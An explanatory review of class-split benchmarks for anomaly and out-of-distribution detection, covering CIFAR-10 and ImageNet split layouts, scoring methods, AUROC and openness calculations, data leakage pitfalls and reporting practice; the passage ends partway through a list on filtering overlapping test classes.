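# Class-Split Benchmarks for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection: How to Build Them and What They Show

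## What a class-split benchmark is and why researchers build one

A class-split benchmark tests whether a detector can flag kinds of input that were missing from its training data. The builder takes one labelled dataset, trains the detector on some of its classes and holds out the rest. The detector then scores images from both groups, and a good detector gives higher scores to images from the held-out classes.

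Such detectors are needed because an image classifier trained on a fixed list of categories assigns one of them to every picture, even when the picture shows something not on the list, and it may do so with high confidence. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, give the example of an online tool that identifies species from naturalists' photographs. If someone uploads a species outside the tool's list, the tool should request expert help. Medical diagnosis tools have the same problem with diseases missing from their training data.

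CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Six are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck). To build a class-split benchmark from it, a researcher can train a detector on the animals only, then run it on test photographs of all ten classes. The animals are the known classes, which many papers call in-distribution or normal. The vehicles are the held-out classes, also called out-of-distribution, unknown or anomalous. The researcher doesn't need new photographs, because the existing labels identify which test images are novel. The researcher can also reverse the split, training on vehicles and holding out animals.

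*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this setup with a set C of known classes and a set U of unseen ones. Every training image has a label in C, while a test image's label may be in C or U. The detector gives each test image a score for whether its label is in C, and a threshold turns that score into a decision.

### Two kinds of change

A truck among animals is a semantic shift because it belongs to a new class, while a horse photographed at dusk or drawn in charcoal is a covariate shift because only its appearance differs. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines a semantic shift as one where the training labels and the new labels do not overlap. Under a covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the relation between an image and its correct label stays the same.

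Most researchers want a detector to react to semantic shift and ignore covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a method that combines several classifiers, counts inputs with only a covariate shift as known because the classifier should be able to label them. But *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, notes that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, a model may have to reject anything that departs from its training data. A hospital might want the system to reject a scan from an unfamiliar machine even if it shows a familiar disease. A class split is the wrong test for that because it is meant to hold the source of the images constant.

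### Three research traditions

Three groups of researchers use class splits, and their work developed largely separately. One group studies anomaly detection, which treats all the known data as a single class. If the known data are the animals in CIFAR-10, for example, the detector has to separate animals from everything else but never has to tell a cat from a dog. Some anomaly detection benchmarks concern covariate shift. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes one of these, the industrial inspection set MVTec-AD, in which the detector learns from flawless products and has to find the defective ones. Other anomaly detection benchmarks are class splits, such as those that treat one handwritten digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies.

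In open-set recognition, the system must sort the animals into their six classes as well as reject the vehicles. Class splits are the standard test for this. The usual practice for CIFAR-10, which Vaze and colleagues follow, is to train on six classes, hold out four, and average the results over five different splits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats detection with one known class as the extreme case of open-set recognition.

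Out-of-distribution detection, a name that dates from 2017, is nearly the same problem as open-set recognition. The two differ mostly by custom. According to Yang and colleagues' survey, open-set researchers split one dataset by class, while out-of-distribution researchers treat a whole dataset as known and use other datasets as novel. The second arrangement is called a cross-dataset benchmark. A typical one pairs CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

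The custom has weakened. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research using models trained to match pictures to text and found no open-set recognition papers of this kind at the leading conferences by June 2024. Out-of-distribution researchers had adopted the class splits as their harder tests, now often using ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Work on tests with a single known class had nearly stopped, partly because scores on the common ones had reached about 99%.

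### How a detector scores an image

Most of the detectors in this literature start from a trained neural network and belong to one of two families.

The first family of scores uses the classifier's output. The network's last layer produces a number for each known class, called a logit, and a larger logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over all classes. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value suggests a novel image. The maximum logit score is the largest logit before this conversion.

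Maximum softmax probability and maximum logit can give different results. If an animal classifier outputs the logits 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 for one image and 12, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 10 for another, both images get the same maximum softmax probability, about 60%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But their maximum logits are 2 and 12, so the first image looks far more novel by that score, since it gave the network little evidence for any class.

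The second family measures distance. Just before its last layer, the network represents each image as a long list of numbers, called its features, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Images that the network processes similarly lie close together. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the points for the fit set, the examples from which it learns what normal data look like. It scores a new image by its distance to the closest stored point, or to the fiftieth closest, for example, which is less sensitive to a stray point. A Mahalanobis detector stores only the centre of each known class and how the points spread around the centres. It scores a new image by its distance to the nearest centre, giving more weight to directions in which the known images vary little. If all the cats, dogs and frogs have similar values for some feature, even a modest difference on that feature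 adds a lot to the distance.

None of these four scores requires an example of a held-out class, and none is obsolete. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes the maximum logit, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores among its seven baselines.

### AUROC, worked out on five images

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen known one.

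Suppose the animal detector gives a cat 0.1, a frog 0.2 and a horse 0.6, where higher means more anomalous. It gives a truck 0.5 and a ship 0.9. Two novel images and three known ones make six pairs. The ship outscores all three animals. The truck outscores the cat and the frog but loses to the horse. That makes five correct pairs out of six, an AUROC of 83%. (A tie would count as half.)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. A result well below 50% means the detector tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order, which happens more often than one might expect. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so doubling every score doesn't change it. It also needs no threshold, although using the detector in practice does. A cut-off of 0.55, for example, would flag the ship, miss the truck and raise a false alarm over the horse. Some papers, including Yang and colleagues'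 *OpenOOD*, give the known images the higher scores, but the resulting percentage is the same.

### Why not use two datasets?

Cross-dataset benchmarks are easier to assemble than class splits and don't require removing classes from the training set. The standard suites still rely on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) pairs CIFAR-10 with several other collections, and the more distant of these differ from it in both content and low-level image statistics. A detector could score high on such a pair by responding to either difference, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

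Ahmed and Courville's main argument against cross-dataset tests is that, in realistic use, a detector should tolerate a change of camera or image compression but react to a change in the object's identity. Two datasets usually differ in both respects. House numbers and room scenes look so unlike CIFAR-10's centred objects that colour and texture are enough to tell them apart. Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, is closer to CIFAR-10 because it also shows objects, but its makers collected and processed their images differently, and a detector may pick up those differences. It also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

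Because both datasets contain dogs, a detector with a near-perfect score on this pair must be separating CIFAR-10's dogs from Tiny ImageNet's. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) relabelled the shared categories as known. The AUROC of ODIN, a refinement of the maximum softmax probability, then fell from 99.8% to 88.8%.

Ahmed and Courville's own demonstration was cruder and more damaging. They took a mixture of three Gaussian curves, fitted it to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images one colour channel at a time, and scored each new image by how improbable its pixels were under the fit. Nothing in such a model represents an object. They graded it by average precision, which summarises how many of the flagged images are truly novel and whose chance level is the share of novel images in the test. On five standard cross-dataset tests the results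 were:

| Novel dataset | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN (scenes), resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 99.2% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |

They report that this compares very well with the detectors in recent papers at the time on all but the last test. They then ran the same model on ten splits, each holding out one CIFAR-10 class. Average precision dropped to 11.2%, where chance is about 10%.

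The fall from 99 to 11 somewhat overstates the change, because the two kinds of test have different chance levels. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet supply 10,000 test images each, so a random score would reach 50% on an even mixture of the two. Still, pixel statistics are nearly enough to solve four of the cross-dataset tests and are almost useless on the splits. Ahmed and Courville did better on the splits with a trained classifier and the maximum softmax probability, averaging 35%.

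### Evidence from ImageNet

Three pixel-level Gaussians show that a detector *could* pass a cross-dataset test by using image statistics. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky investigated, at a larger scale, whether the detectors people actually use depend on such cues. Standard ImageNet classifiers train on 1,000 classes from a parent dataset of about 21,000. The researchers picked 637 other classes from the same parent, so that known and novel images had gone through the same collection process, and spent about 26 hours checking classes and images by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images and works much like a very large class split.

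They ran nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC for the four scores described above. The known images are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns and sketches of the same 1,000 classes in the third.

| Score | Photographs vs. OpenImage-O (another source) | Photographs vs. ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs. ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
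| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

The maximum logit beats the older softmax score by 3.3 points when the novel images come from a different source than the known ones, but by only 0.7 when the source is the same. Of the nine detectors, the one that did best on OpenImage-O beat the softmax score by 5.5 points there but fell slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD. Years of apparent progress thus amounted to less than one point when the novel images differed from the known ones only in subject.

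Every figure in the third column is below 50%, so all four scores tend to rate a sketch of a familiar object as more novel than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. For the nearest-neighbour score, this happens in roughly three pairs out of four. In practice, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that catches 75% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures also rejects 18% of the ordinary photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. It rejects 42% of the correctly labelled paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of known classes. A nearest-neighbour threshold set to catch the same share of ImageNet-OOD pictures rejects 58% and 83% of these two groups, respectively.

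Sketches and embroidery are extreme cases, and a detector that fails on them might still cope with a new camera. But Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also used a separate network to measure visual distance from ImageNet, and compared renditions of known classes with photographs of new classes at a similar distance. Three newer detectors still detected the renditions more easily than the new classes. The difference was not statistically significant for the maximum softmax probability, so the finding that detectors respond more to covariate than to semantic shift applies most clearly to the newer methods.

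One of their checks used networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about any class, so a detector that uses it should not score any image as more novel than another, and AUROC should be near 50%. This held on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored blurred photographs as novel and noisy ones as familiar, which can only come from the images' surface properties.

The problem persists in recent work. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test in which the known classes appear only in altered form and the novel classes are ordinary ImageNet photographs. The maximum logit score reaches an AUROC of 61.3% on this test, while the paper's own method, designed to be less sensitive to appearance, reaches about 80%.

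### What a split leaves in place

Drawing both groups from one dataset removes most or all differences in camera, image size and collection method, but not the differences that come with the classes. Airplanes tend to have sky behind them and ships have water, while deer and horses stand on grass. A detector trained on CIFAR-10's animals could score well on its vehicles by reacting to blue backgrounds and hard grey edges, without representing vehicles at all.

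The finer divisions have the same problem. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019), the longer preprint of their paper, points out that ringneck snakes are small and so mostly appear in someone's hand, and that race cars usually appear on race tracks. If the ringneck snake is the held-out class, a detector of human fingers will do rather well. Ahmed and Courville's remedy is to repeat the test with different classes held out, so that no single coincidence like this decides the result.

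Splitting also has a drawback. As Yang and colleagues' *OpenOOD* mentions, the network has to train on an unusual fragment of a dataset, whereas a cross-dataset test can use all of it. The paper adds that newer cross-dataset tests pair the training dataset with a more similar one, which narrows the gap between the two approaches. But the second dataset still comes from a different source, and in the ImageNet comparison, OpenImage-O made the newer detectors look better than they are, even though its images were selected by hand.

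Someone building a new split can at least run the three-Gaussian model on it first. An average precision well above the share of novel images would mean that pixel values alone help distinguish the held-out classes. This check matters more for a broad division such as animals against vehicles than for the single-class splits that produced the 11%, because the four vehicle classes may share backgrounds and colours that are not unique to any one of them. A low score is weaker evidence that simple image statistics cannot separate the classes. The Gaussian model scored only 58% on the cropped LSUN pictures, apparently because they were so plain and uniform that their pixel values were typical under the model. Ahmed and Courville then scored the same pictures by how few edges they contained and got about 87.5%.

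## Dividing the classes: the common layouts

There are 1,022 ways to divide ten classes into a known group and a held-out group, but researchers mostly use four kinds of division. The table shows them for CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class.

| Layout | Example | Possible splits | Novel share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class known | Frogs known, the other nine held out | 10 | 90% |
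| All but one known | Nine known, frogs held out | 10 | 10% |
| Random division | Any six known, the other four held out | 210 | 40% |
| Broad category | Six animals known, four vehicles held out | 1 | 40% |

The last column is also the chance level for average precision, so a score of 50% would be poor in the first row and very good in the second.

### One class known

In this layout, the detector is trained on one class, say 5,000 photographs of frogs, and has to flag images from the other nine classes. Researchers usually repeat the test with each class in turn as the known one. The layout suits anomaly detection, but Ahmed and Courville discourage it because real one-class problems tend to involve subtle variations of one object rather than unrelated objects.

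Labelled text can also be split this way. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) includes a test in which abstracts of psychology papers are normal and abstracts from six other fields, such as computer science and civil engineering, are anomalies. Five other tests use the first five of the 14 classes in DBpedia, a database of Wikipedia topics. Each treats one of the five classes as normal and the other four as anomalies, so a detector trained on companies has to flag schools, artists, athletes and office holders.

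Tests with this layout can differ greatly in difficulty. Xiao and Fan used language models to turn each text into a list of numbers in 33 ways, and ran ten detectors on each version. With the best version, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 67% when psychology was the known class and 98% when schools was.

### All but one known

Ahmed and Courville recommend the opposite arrangement, which tests whether a detector can identify one new class among many familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, their average precision with the maximum softmax probability was 35% overall, but it ranged from 49% with deer held out to 14% with automobiles held out. A researcher who held out only automobiles would have concluded that the method barely works.

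For finer distinctions they propose five subsets of ImageNet: 12 hounds, 10 kinds of car, 9 colubrid snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi. The spiders are the tarantula, black widow, barn spider, garden spider, wolf spider and *Argiope aurantia*. Each class has roughly 1,300 training images and 50 test images, so holding out the tarantula means training on about 6,500 images of the other five spiders and testing on 250 images of those five and 50 of tarantulas. A full evaluation takes 43 classifiers, one for each held-out class. They also considered beetles, but dropped them because the leaf beetle and ladybug labels sometimes overlapped.

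Some tests with this layout never rotate the held-out class. Xiao and Fan use 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups, and always hold out the group that lists items for sale. For-sale posts probably have features, such as prices, that make them easy to spot whatever the item, and the test has no results from other held-out groups to offset this.

### A random division

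Open-set researchers usually pick the known classes at random, so that their own choice doesn't bias the estimate of how well a detector handles an unspecified new class. The standard split for CIFAR-10 and the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN is six known classes and four held out, while for TinyImageNet it is 20 and 180. *Open-Set Recognition via Augmentation-Based Similarity Learning* (Esmaeilpour, Shu and Liu, 2022) averages results over the usual five splits.

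Five splits drawn from the 210 possible ones don't treat the classes evenly. *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (Moon, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists the class numbers for the five CIFAR-10 splits behind its AUROC scores. Four of the splits hold out frogs, but only one holds out horses. The paper's own method averages 85.0% ± 2.2, and the runner-up averages 83.5% ± 2.3. Different splits could easily reverse the ranking of the two methods.

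A random division also mixes easy and hard cases. The first of these splits trains on airplanes, automobiles, birds, deer, dogs and trucks, and holds out cats, frogs, horses and ships. The detector has to distinguish cats from dogs, which are similar, and frogs from trucks, which are not, but a single score covers both. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, object that such tests don't show when a method will work, because they leave the similarity between known and held-out classes to chance.

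### A division along a broad category

If all the known classes are animals and all the held-out ones are vehicles, the results are easier to interpret. The test shows whether the detector can flag a completely different kind of object, but a good score isn't evidence that it would flag a new breed of dog.

Some datasets have classes that fall into natural groups. In *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Cao, Luo and Klabjan (2020) split Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained on t-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts, and held out sandals, sneakers, ankle boots and bags. Xiao and Fan split Reuters news stories similarly in one of their tests, treating stories about company earnings and acquisitions as normal and stories on all other subjects as anomalies.

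The builder has to choose which side of the split is known, and the choice may affect the score. Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, tested four earlier methods that train without real examples of other classes. The methods reached AUROCs of 70% to 78% with CIFAR-10's animals known and its vehicles held out. All four did better, at 74% to 83%, with the vehicles known and ten other classes held out. This isn't a clean reversal, because those ten classes came from another dataset.

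**CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50.** CIFAR-100 is a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 narrower classes, so researchers can hold out many more classes than CIFAR-10 alone allows. In the CIFAR+10 test, the detector trains on the four vehicle classes of CIFAR-10, and ten animal classes picked at random from CIFAR-100 are held out. CIFAR+50, as Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe it, holds out all 50 of CIFAR-100's animal classes. The total reaches 50 only if babies, boys, girls, men and women are counted as animals, so even a familiar category needs a written definition.

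These tests are not strictly class splits, because the known and held-out images come from two datasets. But the same team made both datasets from the same pool of small web photographs, at the same size, so a detector is much less likely to tell them apart by image quality than it is with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. A builder can check for remaining differences by running the three-Gaussian pixel model on two similar groups, such as the trucks in CIFAR-10 and the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

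**Dogs, other animals and objects in ImageNet.** Palechor and colleagues made three larger tests, called protocols, from the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They chose the groups using WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which "hunting dog" sits below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". Each protocol also has negative classes, which a method may train on as examples of things to reject. The method never trains on the unknown classes.

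| Protocol | Known | Negative | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | All 116 dog classes | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

P1 comes closest to testing animals against non-animals, although its known classes are all dogs and it includes no birds or fish. The unknown classes should be easy to reject, but sorting the known images into 116 kinds of dog is hard. P2 is harder for a detector because the unknown animals share features such as fur with the known dogs. In P3, all three groups contain animals, plants and objects, and known and unknown classes often share a parent category, so no broad difference separates them.

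Palechor and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier trained only on the known classes with one also trained on the negative classes. The second learned to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for negative images. They set each threshold so that 10% of the unknown images were wrongly accepted, then measured the share of known images accepted and classified correctly. On P1, training on the negative classes raised this share from 55% to 67%. On P2 and P3, the gain was only about three percentage points.

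Training a dog classifier to reject wolves and cats helped it reject objects, but training one to reject some hunting dogs did little to help it reject other four-legged animals. To avoid giving a detector such training, a builder can use the negative classes as a second held-out group instead. In P1, the same trained network can then be tested on dogs against other four-legged animals and on dogs against objects.

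Most other ImageNet tests use all 1,000 standard classes as known. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, notes that this makes training require a lot of computation and rules out a large gap between known and unknown classes, since the known ones cover so much. Two other suites, the Semantic Shift Benchmark and ImageNet-X, choose held-out classes by their similarity to the known ones.

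**Food and non-food.** *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) contains photographs of 3.1 million small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. Its 387 food classes include 12 varieties of wheat, and its 57 non-food classes include glass, stones and cigarette butts. The same camera took every picture against the same blue background, so a detector can't use the background to identify a held-out class, as it can in CIFAR-10.

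There are four tasks, all with food as the known side. The other food classes serve as near held-out classes and the non-food classes as far ones:

| Task | Known food classes | Held-out food classes | Held-out non-food classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 380 | 51 |
| Wheat | 12 | 375 | 51 |
| Kernels | 29 | 358 | 51 |
| Food-grade | 324 | 63 | 51 |

The six remaining non-food classes are for tuning detectors and don't appear in the test. In the Food-grade task, the held-out food is damaged or substandard items and nut shells, so the task is closer to quality control than to recognising new foods.

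Averaged over the four tasks and two kinds of network, the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 80% on held-out food and 86% on non-food. The nearest-neighbour score reaches 84% and 92%, although it was the weakest of the four scores on ImageNet-OOD. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the strength of such methods here to the uniform images, which give each class a more compact set of features. This suggests that a ranking of detectors from one broad-category split may not hold on another.

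### Openness

Papers often describe the size of a split by its openness, which is 0% when there are no held-out classes and rises as their number grows relative to the known ones. Esmaeilpour and colleagues give the formula as

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

The detector learns from the training classes. During the test, it should recognise the target classes, which are normally the same as the training classes. The test classes are all the classes in the test, both known and held out.

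With six classes known and four held out, the fraction is 2 × 6 / (10 + 6) = 0.75. Its square root is 0.866, so the openness is 13.4%. CIFAR+10 has four training classes and 14 test classes, which makes the fraction 8 / 18 and the openness 33.3%. For CIFAR+50, the fraction is 8 / 58 and the openness is 62.9%.

Moon and colleagues use the same name for a different formula, 1 − √(known classes / all classes), which gives larger values. The table compares the two formulas and includes the AUROC that Moon and colleagues report for the maximum softmax probability.

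| Test | Known / held out | Openness, first formula | Openness, second formula | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 33.3% | 46.5% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 62.9% | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 / 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% | 57.7% |

These results don't support Esmaeilpour and colleagues' use of openness as a measure of difficulty. CIFAR-10 has the lowest openness in the table, yet the detector does much worse on it than on CIFAR+50. Going from 10 to 50 held-out classes nearly doubles the openness but lowers the detector's AUROC by about one point. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so adding more held-out classes of similar difficulty should hardly change it.

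Openness also depends only on the number of classes, not on what they depict. Training on CIFAR-10's six animal classes and holding out its four vehicle classes gives an openness of 13.4%, the same as training on any six classes chosen at random. Openness is a reasonable summary of the class counts if the paper states which formula it used, but reporting the counts is clearer.

### One name, several tests

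In tables of open-set results, "CIFAR-10" usually means the average over several random splits. Brignac and Mahalanobis use the name for a single split, with the six animals known and the four vehicles held out. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues also use a single split, but they hold out frogs, horses, ships and trucks, the last four classes in the dataset's numbering. All these tests have six known classes and four held-out ones. Unlike Brignac and Mahalanobis's split, however, each of the five splits behind Moon and colleagues' AUROC scores holds out at least two animals while training on others.

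The open-set method ARPL+CS appears in both papers, with an AUROC of 81.9% on the random splits and 78.1% with vehicles held out. The two papers also used different networks, so the splits may not be the reason for the gap. A reader who finds both numbers under the heading "CIFAR-10" can't tell how much of the gap comes from the splits and how much from the networks.

Broad labels can also make a test misleading. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Cao and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one known class, "animals", and cars and trucks into another, "vehicles". They held out the other six classes, including horses and ships. A system that had learned what animals have in common would accept a horse as an animal, which would count as an error in this test.

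CIFAR+50 is the most confusing case. Moon and colleagues publish two sets of splits, one for AUROC and one for the F1 score, which also reflects how well the system classifies the known images. They took the two sets from different earlier papers. Both give only class numbers, but CIFAR-100's standard numbering makes it possible to look up the names:

- The F1 splits come close to the usual description. One holds out exactly the 50 animal classes, and each of the other four replaces one animal with the class "house", probably by mistake.
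- The AUROC splits hold out 50 classes drawn from everything in CIFAR-100 except vehicles. In the first split, 22 of the 50 are not animals, and they include bottles, bridges, clouds and televisions.

The AUROC splits for CIFAR+10 contain only animals, so the comparison between CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 in the openness table changes the kind of held-out class as well as the number. The captions also wrongly give animals as the known classes in both tests, while the paper's text names the four vehicles.

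### What to publish

Nobody can reconstruct a split from a description such as "six random classes" or "all animals". Moon and colleagues had to leave one method out of their comparison because its paper came with neither code nor class lists. Publishing a random seed instead of a class list is risky, because a different program or software version may draw different classes from the same seed.

For every split, a paper should list the known and held-out classes by name and by the dataset's own identifier, because errors like the stray houses are hard to notice in a list of bare numbers. It should also list any negative classes, classes used for tuning, and classes that the builder merged or left out. If the test uses only some of the available images, readers need the file names too. Palechor and colleagues publish the ImageNet identifier and name of every class along with their code. OODDB's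 *OOD Detection Benchmark*, a suite covering objects, textures, scenes and aerial views, provides training and test lists for three random divisions of each dataset.

For a simple split, this takes only a few lines. An animals-against-vehicles test on CIFAR-10 could have the following specification:

- **Known classes:** bird (2), cat (3), deer (4), dog (5), frog (6), horse (7)
- **Held-out classes:** airplane (0), automobile (1), ship (8), truck (9)
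- **Training images:** all 30,000 official training images of the known classes, with a file list for any set aside for validation
- **Test images:** all 10,000 official test images, of which 4,000 are novel

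## Keeping the held-out classes out of training

The held-out classes in a test may not be novel, even if the published list of them is correct. The classifier may have trained on them, the detector's fit set may contain them, or the network's pretraining data may include them. Images labelled as novel may also show known classes. Some of these errors raise the score and others lower it, so a surprisingly high or low score is a reason to check for them.

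### Classifier training

Suppose a builder downloads a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and uses it in a benchmark where animals are the known classes and vehicles are held out. The network has an output for trucks, so it gives most trucks a high truck probability. Their maximum softmax probabilities are then about as high as those of cats, and the AUROC ends up near 50%.

With a distance-based score, the same mistake can make the result look better. Training on labelled trucks pushes their features into a separate cluster, away from the animals. A nearest-neighbour detector that stores only animals will then give the trucks high anomaly scores, because they are far from everything it has stored.

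*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports results for four image networks that had trained on the supposedly novel class, although the detector's fit set left it out. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-100. On single CIFAR-10 classes, the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had an AUROC of 99.0% to 99.8%. With the same CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC was only 92.6% and 97.0% on CIFAR-100 images, whose classes the networks had not trained on. The comparison is rough because the classes differ, but a 99% AUROC on a class the classifier has trained on is poor evidence that the detector can flag a new class.

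A classifier for CIFAR-10's six animals should have six outputs, and its training list should contain no images with any of the four vehicle labels. A ten-output network is unusable even if the builder ignores four of the outputs. Held-out images should not be used for tuning either. Vaze and colleagues limit their main comparison to methods that use no extra data for training or for choosing between models, which excludes one method that had picked its model using real images of unknown classes.

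### The fit set

Balachandran accidentally found a leak into the fit set while auditing a detector on Tobacco, a collection of scanned documents. The detector runs each document through a network once normally and 25 times with some of its components switched off. It uses 77 numbers to summarise how the features change, fits a single Gaussian to these numbers for the known documents, and scores a new document by its distance from the Gaussian's centre.

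The split treated memos as novel because they resemble the known classes, which should make the test hard. But the network had trained on memos, and the fit set included their training examples. The detector correctly rated memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as failure, so the detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance.

Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. The first kept the same network and fit set but used advertisements, which the network had not trained on, as the novel class. This gave 93.6%. The second deleted memos and retrained the network, which gave 91.1%. The table shows averages over five training runs.

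| Treatment of memos | Audited detector | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Supervised reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training and in the fit set | 32.6% | 55.5% | 63.4% | 100% |
| Deleted, network retrained | 91.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 98.5% |

The audited detector scored 82% to 89% on three other document classes, each removed in turn from the training data before retraining. Balachandran also retrained 15 text networks on 20 Newsgroups, bringing the total to 35, and the below-chance scores did not return.

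A leak of this kind doesn't always produce a score below 50%. If a builder leaves all ten CIFAR-10 classes in the fit set and treats each one as novel in turn, a detector's ten AUROCs must average 50%, because every pair of classes is compared once in each direction. A class near the centre of the known images scores below that average, and one at the edge scores above it. With Balachandran's ResNet-50, leaked automobiles scored 25% and leaked cats 78%. A reader would probably notice something wrong with 25% but could mistake 78% for an ordinary result on a hard class.

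**A warning sign.** The last column of the table comes from a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups and tested on other examples. It measures whether the features contain enough information to separate the two groups, but it isn't a detector because it needs labels for the novel class. A network trained on memos has learned to separate them from other documents, so this classifier does almost perfectly, while detectors fitted on memos do badly.

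Balachandran turned this contrast into a rule that flags a split if the supervised reader reaches at least 95% and every unsupervised detector stays below 65%. A class that is new but hard should fail the first condition. In 20 Newsgroups, for example, the unsupervised detectors scored only 51% to 60% on posts about Macintosh hardware, even though the network had never trained on that group. The supervised reader reached only 88%, so the rule correctly did not flag the split.

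To validate the rule, Balachandran used the four image networks and set up 52 tests:

- In 20, the fit set contained the supposedly novel class (or a group of five classes, for CIFAR-100). The rule flagged 18.
- In another 20, the networks and classes were the same but the fit set left the class out. The rule flagged none.
- In 12, the novel images came from another dataset. The rule flagged one.

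Both missed leaks involved the cat class, once with each type of network. The false alarm came from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel data. The supervised reader reached 95.3% and the best detector 63.5%, each within two points of its threshold. No CIFAR-10 image was in the fit set, but the two datasets cover similar subjects, so the features of CIFAR-10 images fall among those of CIFAR-100. The vision transformer scored 91.9% on the same pair and did not trigger an alarm.

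These are good results, but they come from only four networks, and they test the second half of the rule much more than the first. The supervised reader scored above 95% in 51 of the 52 tests, so the unsupervised score alone decided nearly every case. Balachandran also counts the second group of 20 as clean, but only the fit set was clean. The classifier had trained on those classes, so a split can pass this check and still have the inflated scores described above.

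The rule is also less reliable on the leak that inspired it. Balachandran recommends applying it to the network's ordinary features, but it flagged the memos there in only two of five runs. It flagged them clearly only when applied to the audited detector's own 77 numbers.

Refitting the detector without the suspect class is more dependable. Across the 20 matched pairs, the best detector scored 25% to 78% with the class in the fit set and 81% to 100% without it. This takes one more detector fit and no retraining of the network. A neighbourhood index, which measures how much novel images mix with known ones, did no better than chance at finding these leaks, because the leaked classes form separate clusters. Someone who has the labels for the fit set can check directly that it contains no held-out examples.

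Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 standard cross-dataset pairs, and it again flagged only the hard CIFAR pair. It passed CIFAR-10 against STL-10, another set of object photographs, which shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Most of the "novel" images in that test therefore show known classes. The rule can't detect this because the fault is in the test images, not the fit set.

### The test images

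Builders usually try to avoid such overlap by comparing class names. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, describe a careful version of this for tests in which all 1,000 standard ImageNet classes are known. They start from the parent dataset, ImageNet-21K, remove the known classes and then filter the rest:

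- **Broader and narrower terms.** "Brown bear" is a known class, so "bear" has to go.
- **Parts and wholes.** A picture of a pool table usually includes pool balls, which are a known class.
- **Duplicates.** "Hen" appears twice in ImageNet-21K under different identifiers.
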